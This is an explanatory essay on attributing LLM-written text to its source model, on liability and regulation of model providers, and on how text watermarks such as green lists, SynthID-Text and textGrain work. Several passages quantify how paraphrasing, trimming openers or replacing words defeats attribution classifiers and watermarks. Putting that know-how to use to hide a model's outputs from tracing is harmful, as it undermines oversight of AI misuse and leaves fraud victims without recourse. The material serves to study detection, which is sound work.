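A fraudster could have a second LLM rewrite the messages. Sun and colleagues had another LLM rewrite their five chat models' answers, then trained new classifiers on the rewritten texts. The classifiers still identified the original model with 91.4% accuracy when the answers were paraphrased, and 58.1% when they were summarised. Traces of the first model therefore survive a rewrite, but a classifier trained only on ordinary answers could miss them.

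Modarres and colleagues removed more of the clues, using eight model families and a simpler classifier. Accuracy was 81% on the original answers and 72% after a full paraphrase. When they also cut words from the beginning and end and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation, accuracy fell to 56%, still well above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Mixed authorship reduced accuracy more. *Who's Behind the Text?* also reports results on an older benchmark of news articles from seven small open-weight models. ATLAS was right 99.8% of the time on articles that the models wrote alone. On articles in which the models revised and continued human writing, it was right 42% of the time, and none of the nine other methods exceeded 33%. A fraudster who pastes an old scam script into a model and asks for improvements would produce this kind of text.

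Classifiers are also more accurate on longer text. When Sun and colleagues gave their classifier only the start of each answer, accuracy rose as they included more tokens and levelled off at around 256. The classifier was right about half the time from a single token, mainly because chat models open their answers in characteristic ways. A fraudster would remove that clue by deleting an opening such as "Certainly!" before sending a scam message. A 40-token text message is also much shorter than the length at which accuracy levelled off.

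### Detecting AI text in general

Most commercial detectors look for general signs of machine writing, so they don't need a secret key as watermark detectors do. They aren't designed to identify which model wrote a text. Their false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts they wrongly flag.

When models change, accuracy falls much less for telling AI text from human text than for identifying which model wrote it. In the hardest test in *Who's Behind the Text?*, which used new genres and later model versions, ATLAS detected 97% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones.

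The best general detectors have even lower reported error rates. *Frontier models need only one text* tested detectors on 9,687 English texts written by people. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none as AI-written, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Zero errors in that many texts is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.03%. Each detector caught 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-written. One of the paper's researchers works for Pangram.

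Detectors did worse in other measurements. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors, an open version of Pangram and a free tool called Binoculars, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Capable LLMs did not yet exist, so every flag was an error. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, about 0.3%, which is close to what chance would produce if their errors were unrelated. In that case, the two error rates multiply to about 0.3%, so at least one must be above 5%. Requiring both detectors to agree therefore removed most of the false positives.

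Free detectors can also miss most AI text when set to raise few false alarms. *Who's Behind the Text?* tested four of them at settings that flagged 1% of human texts, and they caught 10% to 31% of the AI texts, depending on the detector and the test. Detectors that the researchers had trained on similar texts caught at least 93%.

False-positive rates also depend on what counts as AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found high false-positive rates, even for Pangram, under some definitions of AI text. An investigator who wants to catch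 a fraudster's lightly edited messages would need one of these broader definitions and would have to accept more false accusations.

### What a flag is worth

Even with a low false-positive rate, most of a detector's flags can be false if the model in question wrote few of the texts. Suppose the police run a detector for one model on 10,000 messages, and it flags 80% of that model's texts and 1% of all others. If the model wrote 100 of the messages, the detector would flag about 80 of those correctly and about 99 others wrongly.

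| Share of messages from the model | Messages from the model | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% |

The detector is the same in both rows. Only the base rate, the share of messages that really came from the model, has changed.

Forensic scientists separate these two factors with a formula, which *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) applies to disputed texts:

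posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Here a flag is 80 times as likely for a text from the model as for any other text (a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.01 = 80). If 5% of texts come from the model, a flag raises the odds that a text is one of them from 1:19 to 80:19, a probability of 81%. If only 0.1% do, the odds rise from 1:999 to 80:999, a probability of 7%.

A flagged message with a 7% chance of being one the police want can still be a useful lead. The detector has cut 10,000 messages to 108, including eight of the ten they want. Checking about 13 wrong messages for each right one may be worthwhile if the next step is to compare phone numbers or bank accounts, but demanding users' chat records from the provider could expose many people who had nothing to do with the fraud.

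More flags on texts from the same sender can help. Two independent flags would give a likelihood ratio of 80 × 80 = 6,400, which raises a base rate of 0.1% to a probability of 86%. But the 500 scam messages would not give 500 independent results. If they are variations on one script, whatever causes the detector to misclassify one message will probably cause it to misclassify the others.

In a criminal court, an 81% chance that a particular model wrote a message would fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it would not identify who had used the model. An expert witness could instead report the likelihood ratio and leave the court to judge the prior odds from the other evidence. To calculate that ratio, the expert would need error rates from texts like the one in dispute. The classifier's own probability can't be used instead, because it already includes prior odds set by the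 training data. If that data contained equal numbers of texts from five models, each model starts with a 20% chance of being the source. Forensic comparison of human authors has a similar problem. No existing method gives reliable likelihood ratios without a separate step to calibrate its scores, according to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026).

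A likelihood ratio of 80 may also be too high for an unfamiliar text. In its hardest test, ATLAS wrongly attributed at least 19% of the texts from the other four families to Claude, so a verdict of "Claude" had a likelihood ratio of about 5 at most. If 5% of the messages in a case came from Claude, at most about 22% of such verdicts would be right.

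## Why untraceable harm is used to argue for duties before release

A court with only a 22% chance of having identified the right model could not fairly make that model's provider pay for a fraud. Cebrian and colleagues reason from failures like this to a conclusion about the law. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. To fine a provider or recall its model after harm, a regulator must show that the model produced the harmful output.
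2. Investigators often cannot show this.
3. Providers can therefore expect to escape many of the penalties that the law threatens.
4. A provider that expects to escape has too little reason to pay for safeguards.
5. Regulators can enforce duties before release without tracing any particular harm, so the law should rely on those duties instead.

The claims about deterrence belong to economics, and whether the conclusion follows depends mostly on them.

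Regulators also need to identify the model less often than the argument suggests, because they need that link only to act against the model's provider. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in a clone of President Biden's voice, urging them to skip the primary election. Cebrian and colleagues report that analysts traced the audio to the company ElevenLabs, and they take its refusal to comment as a hint that it could not confirm the finding. The US Federal Communications Commission still fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. Investigators had followed the calls through the telephone network, so they did not need proof from the audio.

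Cebrian and colleagues recommend watermarks, cryptographic signatures and usage logs to make outputs easier to trace. If these worked, investigators could identify more sources, and penalties after harm would again deter misuse. They also recommend stricter release controls and limits on access to powerful models, which would prevent some misuse whether or not anyone could trace it. A lawmaker could accept the argument as a reason to require logs, which make liability more effective, and still reject mandatory safety tests.

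### Liability and regulation in Shavell's framework

Economists compared liability with regulation long before LLMs existed. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), which became a standard reference, sets out four considerations: how much the party creating a risk knows about it compared with the regulator, whether that party could pay for the harm, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

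Firms usually know more than regulators about the risks they create, which is a reason to prefer liability to prescribed precautions. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes will compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents, so the regulator doesn't need to know either figure. A regulator who prescribes precautions without this knowledge can choose the wrong ones. LLM developers know more than regulators about their own models, but liability may discourage them from learning more. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks. Because society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks, he calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check their work before harm occurs.

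The case for regulation is stronger when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for. A company with $20 million cannot lose more than $20 million, so the threat of a $100 million award deters it little more than the threat of a $20 million one. The largest LLM providers could pay very large awards, but a start-up or a hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded model could not.

Firms can escape lawsuits because the harm is spread thinly over many people, because it appears only years later, or because nobody can tell who caused it. Untraceable misuse of an LLM is an example of the last problem. This is a reason to regulate, but it is only one of four considerations in Shavell's framework and does not settle the question.

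Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation before release, because courts act only when harm has occurred. If 100 models each have a 10% chance of causing serious harm, courts would hear roughly ten cases, while a regulator would have to check all 100 releases.

Shavell found that the activities American law leaves mainly to liability generally have features that favour liability, while hazards to health and the environment have features that favour regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he showed that either alone generally controls risks badly. Under regulation, the regulator knows too little about the risk, and under liability, firms expect that some victims will not sue or that they themselves will be unable to pay in full. Using both is generally better because a regulator can set a minimum for everyone,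 while the prospect of damages can still persuade a firm to do more when it knows its own product is unusually dangerous. This supports adding duties before release, but not moving away from liability.

Firms may also take care because unsafe products lose customers. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that, for a wide range of products, liability adds little to market pressure and existing safety rules. This reasoning applies poorly to LLM misuse because the victims are often not the customers. The nine people who lost their savings did not choose the model the fraudster used, and the fraudster would have preferred one that refused less.

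### How often harm must be traced

An example shows how much tracing is needed for deterrence. Suppose a provider is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Safeguards costing $4 million would cut that chance to 4%, reducing the expected harm from $10 million to $4 million. The $6 million saving exceeds the cost of the safeguards, so they are worth buying.

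Now suppose the law makes the provider pay for any harm traced to its model, however careful it was. This is strict liability. If q is the chance that the provider ends up paying once harm has occurred, the safeguards reduce its expected payments by $6 million × q. It gains from buying them only if

6q > 4, or q > 2/3.

If the provider expects to pay for half of the harm its model causes, the safeguards cost it $4 million and save it $3 million, so a provider that cares only about money will skip them.

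Under a negligence rule, the provider pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the court regards these safeguards as reasonable care, the provider can expect to pay no damages if it buys them and $10 million × q if it doesn't, so it gains from buying them whenever q is above 40%. *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) explained this difference and gave a more extreme example. Where care cost 10 and a careless party could expect to owe 300, that party would take care even if it escaped liability 95% of the time. A small chance of being traced is therefore enough to make cheap precautions against large harms worth buying, provided that courts apply a negligence rule and recognise the right precautions.

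In this calculation, q is the combined chance of identifying the model, proving causation and establishing legal responsibility. If those chances are 70%, 60% and 50%, which are invented figures, q is 21%. Perfect identification would raise it only to 30%, still too low for either rule to work in the example.

Courts could make up for the harms a provider doesn't pay for by raising the damages for those it does. If a provider pays for only one harm in four, courts can make it pay four times the damage from that one, so that on average it pays for all the harm it causes. If it pays for a fraction q of harms, the multiplier is 1/q. The next table applies this multiplier under strict liability.

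| Chance of paying (q) | Saving from safeguards with ordinary damages | Damages multiplied by 1/q | Assets below which the provider skips the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6 million | $100 million | $67 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $200 million | $133 million |
| 25% | $1.5 million | $400 million | $267 million |
| 10% | $0.6 million | $1 billion | $667 million |
| 1% | $0.06 million | $10 billion | $6.7 billion |

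If the provider can pay the multiplied award, its saving from the safeguards returns to $6 million in every row. If the award exceeds its assets, it can lose only those assets, so the saving shrinks. When its assets fall below two thirds of the award, it stops buying the safeguards. A large company might still be deterred when the chance of paying is 10%, but a small one would not. No multiplier helps if that chance is zero, as it may be for somebody who anonymously releases an altered model.

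A court would also have to estimate q, which means estimating how much harm nobody has traced. If it applied one multiplier to the whole industry, providers whose models were unusually hard to trace would pay too little and the others too much.

Providers can also influence their own chance of being caught. Suppose that without usage logs the provider in the example has a 10% chance of paying ordinary damages under strict liability. It skips the safeguards and expects to pay $1 million. Logs that raised the chance to 80% would make the safeguards worth buying, and the provider would spend $4 million on them and expect to pay $3.2 million in damages. The logs would leave the provider $6.2 million worse off, even before the cost of storing them, but would reduce the combined cost of harm and safeguards from $10 million to $8 million. Liability alone therefore gives providers a financial reason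 to stay untraceable, which is a strong argument for making logs compulsory.

A direct duty to install the safeguards needs much smaller penalties. If an inspector has an 80% chance of noticing that they are missing, a fine of just over $5 million is enough to make the provider spend $4 million on them. Even the company with $20 million could pay that fine. However, the regulator must know that the safeguards work. If they cut the chance of harm only from 10% to 8%, the rule forces the provider to spend $4 million to prevent $2 million of expected harm. Critics of testing models in advance doubt that regulators can judge this well.

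### Dividing damages among possible sources

Lawmakers could instead change how liability works. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more probably than not caused the harm. If there is only a 30% chance that even the most likely model wrote a fraud message, no provider pays damages. Shavell showed that such a threshold can badly weaken deterrence when a firm can predict that the probability that it caused the harm will usually fall below the threshold.

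His alternative is proportional liability, under which a defendant with a 30% chance of having caused a loss pays 30% of it. If the probabilities are accurate, each firm's expected payments equal the harm it causes, so firms have the right incentive even though courts never identify the source of any particular loss.

American courts have used a version of this rule. Millions of women took the drug DES during pregnancy, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. Several hundred companies had sold the drug, and the women usually could not say which one had made theirs. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that each defendant should pay according to its market share.

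Market shares are easier to find than probabilities of causation, but dividing liability by market share gives providers less incentive to invest in safety. Suppose the provider in the example has 30% of the LLM market and pays 30% of all untraceable harm. Its $4 million of safeguards still prevent $6 million of expected harm, but its own expected liability falls by only 30% of that, or $1.8 million. Other providers save the rest. The provider would need a market share above two thirds to save more than it spends on safeguards.

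Shavell's remedy is to weight each firm's share by how dangerous its product is. If all models are equally risky, the provider with 30% of the market accounts for $10 million of about $33.3 million in expected harm. After it installs the safeguards, it accounts for $4 million of about $27.3 million, or 14.6%. With the weighted share, its liability falls by $6 million, the full reduction in expected harm.

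To calculate those weights, a court would need to know how often people misuse each model, and that information is missing when misuse can't be traced. Tests before release could provide a rough substitute, such as how often each model agrees to write a scam. Proportional liability might therefore depend on the testing duties it was supposed to replace.

Courts would also have to decide what counts as a market share. A hosted service can report how many tokens it sold, but a developer of downloadable weights does not know how much people use them. People may also have written some of the messages without AI. If sources other than the known providers account for 40% of the harm, those providers should together pay only the other 60%. Shavell likewise argues that the remaining firms should not have to cover the shares of firms that have closed or cannot pay.

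A court could instead take its probabilities from a classifier such as ATLAS. But ATLAS tends to attribute Gemini's texts to Claude, so unless an expert first corrected for such errors, Anthropic would pay for fraud committed with Google's model.

Proportional liability also has general drawbacks. Shavell expected it to bring more lawsuits, more trials and more defendants per trial, because parties would argue over exact probabilities. It can also seem unfair to make a defendant pay for harm it probably did not cause. He considered this objection weaker for large firms paying damages than for people facing punishment, and he thought the proportional approach most attractive where uncertainty about causes is common. Untraceable LLM misuse is such a case, but the probability estimates are not yet good enough for the approach to work well.

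### Easier proof for claimants

A court can also presume a fact and leave the defendant to disprove it. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards the claimant, who could not show whose shot hit him. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible. This approach would be much harder to justify with thousands of possible models, most of whose developers had nothing to do with the message, than with two known people who had both fired.

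The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, contains presumptions of a different kind. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can have the court presume it.

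These rules make it easier to prove how a known model caused harm, but a claimant still has to find the manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss, so the nine people who sent their savings to the fraudster would probably have no claim under it even if they could identify the model. Someone injured after following a chatbot's medical advice would have a better chance of a successful claim.

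A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims based on fault, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Under certain conditions, courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. Claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, so the fraud victims would have had to connect the messages to a model and the messages to their losses.

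### Identified models in American courts

In the United States, a claimant who has identified the model faces further obstacles. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) examined how American law would treat model outputs that help with crimes, contribute to deaths or defame people. They concluded that companies would often escape liability, frequently because the law requires a particular state of mind.

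Henderson and colleagues discuss *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a case about a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, but the publisher had admitted that it intended to assist criminals. An LLM provider is unlikely to admit that. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an attack by the Islamic State, because the link between the companies' services and the attack was too weak. Henderson and colleagues infer that a provider would probably not be an accomplice just because it knows in general that its model sometimes gives dangerous advice.

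Negligence gives claimants a broader basis for a claim, since they can argue that the provider should have taken better precautions. But American courts have often refused to apply it to published information. One court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable for wrongly describing a deadly species as edible. The provider can also blame any user who got past its safeguards.

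The law can discourage safety work. A company that studies its model's harmful answers may gain the knowledge that makes it liable. Human corrections may also weaken its claim to immunity under Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by other people. Henderson and colleagues therefore want courts in AI defamation cases to consider whether the developer followed standard practices for reducing the risk, instead of looking for intent. Companies that followed those practices would be protected from liability by a safe harbour. The paper also suggests having a regulator certify safeguards in advance. These reasons for acting before release would still apply if investigators could trace every output.

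A safe harbour works only if standard practice is good enough. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owners negligent because the boat lacked a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. If LLM developers as a group neglected an inexpensive safeguard, a safe harbour based on their usual practice would protect them from a similar judgment.

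### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Strict liability would free claimants from having to prove fault, but it would not help them find the source of the harm. In the worked example, it needs more tracing than negligence does to give providers the same incentive to take care. A careful provider would still be liable for the remaining 4% chance of harm, so taking care would only reduce the damages it could expect to pay, whereas under negligence it would owe nothing.

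Strict liability has an advantage over negligence in deciding whether to release a model at all. Suppose the release would earn the provider $5 million and benefit nobody else. Safeguards would cost $4 million and still leave $4 million of expected harm, so the total cost would exceed the benefit. A careful provider under a negligence rule would pay only for the safeguards and release the model anyway. Under strict liability with perfect tracing, it would expect to pay the full $8 million if it released the model, so it would not release it.

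The assumption that only the developer benefits is unrealistic for most LLMs. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it can account for benefits to others. A provider may collect only a small part of its model's value to users, so making it pay for all the harm could stop useful releases. Henderson and colleagues also oppose strict liability, which they fear could shut down a promising industry.

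Ramakrishnan would extend negligence law instead. A jury could hear a case without further evidence that the developer had been careless if the model behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or if it clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. This would help someone defrauded by an AI agent that acted without being instructed to. The rule would less clearly cover a model that wrote a plausible bank notice because a user asked for one.

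Compulsory insurance would deal with providers that are too small to pay for the harm they cause. In the example, an uninsured provider with $20 million in assets would save only $1.2 million by installing the safeguards, even if investigators traced every harm. If the law required it to insure against the full $100 million, its premium would be at least $10 million without safeguards and could fall to about $4 million with them. The provider would then have a reason to spend $4 million on the safeguards, provided the insurer could check that they existed and worked.

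Insurance does not make harm easier to trace. If the provider would have to pay for only a quarter of the harm, an insurer would need to collect $2.5 million in premiums without safeguards and $1 million with them. The $1.5 million discount would not cover the cost of the safeguards.

Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should remain responsible when others misuse their systems, and they cite nuclear power as a precedent. Since 1957, the US Price-Anderson Act has limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents to the amount of insurance available to it. Nuclear operators are also liable for harm that other people cause if the operators failed to provide adequate security. Kierans and colleagues propose linking a similar cap on AI companies' liability to safety certification. The comparison is useful for very large harms from a known source. It is less useful for altered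 LLMs, because a government knows where its nuclear plants are and who runs them but may not know that someone is running an altered LLM on a home computer.

### Should the toolmaker be responsible?

Some critics argue that developers should not have to answer for what users do with their models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objected to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, on these grounds in 2024. He compared a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose developer cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. He wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses instead of the development of general-purpose software.

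The economic reply is that the duty should depend on who can prevent harm at a reasonable cost, however much the user is to blame. The fraudster is more to blame than the provider, but may be impossible to find and unable to repay the victims. If $4 million of safeguards prevent $6 million of harm, they are worth requiring. A word processor is different mainly because its developer has few ways to stop a fraudster without obstructing everyone else.

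Howard's objection is more persuasive when safeguards do little or users can easily avoid them. Suppose 70% of the harm that the safeguards prevent on one model happens anyway, because users switch to another model or manage without one, as the planner of the campaign against the Japanese prime minister apparently did. The real saving falls from $6 million to $1.8 million, and the $4 million is no longer worth spending. Applying the same duty to every hosted service would reduce this switching but would not affect copies of open-weight models that people already have.

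### Lawsuits in which nobody disputes the model

Another objection is that the source of the output is known in many of the best-known lawsuits. Ramakrishnan cites several of the early cases, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*. In the Raine case, parents sued OpenAI in California in 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They had his conversations with ChatGPT, so they did not need a classifier or a watermark to identify the model. The dispute is about causation and responsibility, as OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had misused it.

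These cases show that better tracing alone would not make liability work. They are weak evidence of how common untraceable harm is, because victims who cannot identify a model have no provider to sue. The early suits also tend to involve harm to the person using the chatbot, whose account contains a record of the conversations, whereas fraud victims have only the messages they received. Untraceability is therefore likely to matter most where one person uses a model to harm someone else.

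Duties before release could still help in a case like Raine. If a company has to document its tests and decisions, a court can later see what the company knew about a danger and which precautions it rejected. Those records would help establish fault, although they would not prove that a particular conversation caused a death.

### Breaches that are also hard to trace

Regulators also need evidence to enforce duties before release, which supporters of these duties can overlook. If a regulator finds an unmarked text and accuses a provider of failing to watermark its outputs, the provider can reply that another model wrote it. The regulator then faces the original problem of tracing the text to its source. This problem is more serious for some duties than for others.

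| Duty on the provider | Evidence of a breach that needs no tracing | Case in which tracing still matters |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and file the results before release | The provider is offering the model and has filed nothing | Somebody releases a model anonymously |
| Mark all outputs | The regulator generates its own sample and finds no mark | The provider removes the mark only for some customers |
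| Keep usage logs | An inspector finds that logs are missing | The provider has deleted selected conversations |
| Report serious misuse | Internal messages show that the provider knew of an incident | Nobody outside the company has connected the incident to its model |

A regulator can usually check what a known provider did before release by examining its documents or using the model. Rules about what happens after release depend more on tracing. Cebrian and colleagues say that reporting incidents, retaining watermarks and documenting adversarial tests all assume that outputs can be traced to models. That is largely true of incident reports, but a regulator can read a test report without having seen any harmful output. Cebrian and colleagues also fear that, without attribution, companies will be unable to show that they took reasonable care, but a test report can help them do so.

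Duties before release avoid the problem of tracing only if the regulator already knows who the developer is. Somebody who uploads an altered model under a false name can ignore both a filing rule and the threat of a lawsuit, because nobody knows whom to penalise.

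## Watermarks in a model's text

A text watermark can link a text to a model without anybody storing the conversation. The provider changes how its model makes random choices so that the text contains a statistical pattern, which a detector can find with a secret key. The provider has to build this in before people use the model, and EU law now requires it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all adopted text watermarks.

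### Steering the next word

An LLM normally settles each choice of token with a random number. With a watermark, software derives that number from the key and the text so far:

1. The model computes probabilities for the next token as usual.
2. The software puts the key and the last few tokens through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. The same input always gives the same number.
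3. That number generates a score for every candidate token.
4. The software picks a token using both the probabilities and the scores, so that tokens with high scores come up more often than chance would allow.

Anyone with the key can repeat steps 2 and 3 on a finished text and check whether its tokens have unusually high scores. They don't need the prompt or the model's probabilities, which the likelihood tests of Radvand and colleagues require. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look as random as die rolls, but someone who knows pi can later work out where they came from.

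Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, used the simplest kind of score. Before each token, the hash divides the vocabulary at random into a green list and the rest, and the software adds a fixed bonus to the model's raw score for every green token. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", suppose that "the" and "your" are green and the bonus is 1. The probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.49 and that of "your" from 0.15 to 0.22, while "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.24, so the chance of a green word rises from 48% to over 70%. The green list changes with the preceding words, so the mark doesn't favour any word throughout the text.

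### Counting green words

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and a detector examines a 200-token passage. Unmarked text would contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = 7.07. If the detector finds 130, the excess in standard deviations is

z = (130 − 100)/7.07 = 4.2.

Only about one unmarked passage in 70,000 would score that high by chance. For a given proportion of green words, the z-score grows with the square root of the passage's length. A 40-token text message with the same proportion would have 26 green words and a z-score of 1.9, and about 4% of unmarked messages would score at least that high.

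Editing a fraction of the words can remove a much larger fraction of the signal. Suppose, as an illustration and not a description of any company's method, that each green list depends on the four preceding words and somebody replaces a quarter of the words at random. A word still counts as evidence only if it and the four words before it are all intact, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or 24%. The excess of 30 green words shrinks to about seven, and z falls to 1.0.

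| Words replaced | Signal that survives | Expected z | Passages detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.2 | 98% |
| 10% | 59% | 2.5 | 57% |
| 25% | 24% | 1.0 | 10% |

If the list depended on only one preceding word, 56% of the signal would survive the heavier edit and z would be 2.4. But the mark would then favour the same words after every "the", making the pattern easier for outsiders to notice and copy.

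In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) designed a watermark that does not depend on the preceding words. Their key is a long list of random numbers that the model uses in order, and the detector searches for the stretch of the list that best matches the text, allowing for edits. Replacing one word therefore does not affect the evidence from the next. In the illustration, 75% of the signal would survive and z would be 3.2. However, the detector must try many possible alignments, which takes more computing and gives unmarked text more chances to match by accident.

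### Keeping the average unchanged

The green-list method slightly changes what a model writes, even when averaged over all possible keys. If the model would choose one word 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, a bonus of 1 lowers the first word's average frequency to about 88%. Less likely words therefore appear a little more often than they would without the watermark.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method without this bias while working at OpenAI in 2022. He recounts in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (2026) that it never became a paper because the field had moved on by the time he sat down to write one. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. It then calculates r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that token, and picks the token with the highest result. Here is one possible set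 of numbers for the toy example.

| Token | Probability p | Number r from the key | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The software writes "the". With another key it might write a different word, and across all keys it writes "all" exactly 44% of the time, "the" 33%, and so on. The detector recomputes r for each token and adds up −ln(1 − r). This score averages 1 per token in unmarked text. In marked text, it averages 1.5 for a token that had a probability of 50% and 2.9 for one that had a probability of 10%.

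With Aaronson's method, a user who repeats a prompt to get a different answer would receive the same one again. This is because a provider cannot, in practice, change its key for every answer, and with a fixed key, the same preceding tokens always lead to the same next token.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which the company published in *Nature* in 2024 and uses in Gemini, keeps some randomness by running a tournament. The software draws several tokens from the model's probabilities, pairs them off, and uses the key to score each one 0 or 1. The token with the higher score in each pair advances to the next round, with ties broken at random.

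A tournament with one match shows why this doesn't change a word's average probability. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "warm" or "cold". If the key gives "warm" a 1 and "cold" a 0, "warm" wins unless both competitors are "cold", so its probability is 75%. If the scores are reversed, it is 25%, and if they are equal, it stays at 50%. The average over all keys is still 50%. The winner has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% for a word chosen without the key, and the detector adds up this small difference over many words and rounds. The average stays the same only if each match has two competitors. SynthID-Text also has a setting with more competitors, which gives a stronger signal but distorts the probabilities.

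### The marks in Claude and ChatGPT

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic adds it at the model level, so it is the same whether people use Claude in Anthropic's own apps or through a cloud company such as Amazon. Anthropic gives no detection rates in its explanation, but says that light edits will probably leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite will remove it.

Sampling settings can also weaken the watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the mark may be unreliable in six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, if a customer changes the temperature or related settings. One likely reason is that at a low temperature two draws nearly always produce the same word, so the tournament has no different words to choose between.

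In October 2026, OpenAI introduced its own method, textGrain, which lets the company set how much of the model's randomness the key may control. *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, goes through an example from OpenAI's technical report. A model has written "The morning was", and its candidates for the next word are "warm" (0.30), "cold" (0.25), "mild" (0.15), and "calm", "sunny" and "bright" (0.10 each).

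First, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the words into random blocks. "Warm" and "calm" form a block with a total probability of 0.40, "cold" and "sunny" one with 0.35, and "mild" and "bright" one with 0.25. The software then prepares several alternative sets of block probabilities, called columns, which average out to the original ones, and uses the key to select a column. Here the blocks' probabilities become 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27. Finally, the software draws a block with those probabilities, then draws a word from that block in proportion to the words' original probabilities. With this key, "cold" has a probability of 0.49 and "warm" 0.03.

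OpenAI limits these shifts with an "entropy budget". Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, and an even choice between two words has one bit. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, includes a simpler example from Xiang Li, the technical report's first author. Half of the keys raise the chance of "warm" from 50% to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. A 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits of entropy, so the key removes 12% of the randomness, whereas Aaronson's method removes all of it. A larger budget gives a stronger watermark but makes repeated answers more alike.

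| Method | Average over all keys | Choice of word once the key and preceding tokens are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | Slightly distorted | Partly random |
| Aaronson's proposal | Unchanged | Fully determined |
| SynthID-Text, two competitors per match | Unchanged | Partly random |
| textGrain | Unchanged | Partly random, within a set budget |

The textGrain detector adds up token scores in the same way as Aaronson's. In theory, unmarked 200-token passages would score 200 on average, and only 1% would exceed about 234. Because a real system has one fixed key and rounds its calculations, the threshold also needs checking against actual texts, according to OpenAI's report. When a sequence of preceding tokens recurs, the detector counts only the first occurrence, since the repeats would reuse the same random numbers. Pooling the 500 scam messages would give the police 20,000 tokens to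 test instead of 40, but if the messages are variations on one script, the detector would ignore much of that text.

OpenAI tested textGrain at a target false-positive rate of 1%. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". 机器之心 reports that in a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. That decline is close to the one in the green-list illustration, which makes sense because textGrain's scores also depend on the preceding tokens.

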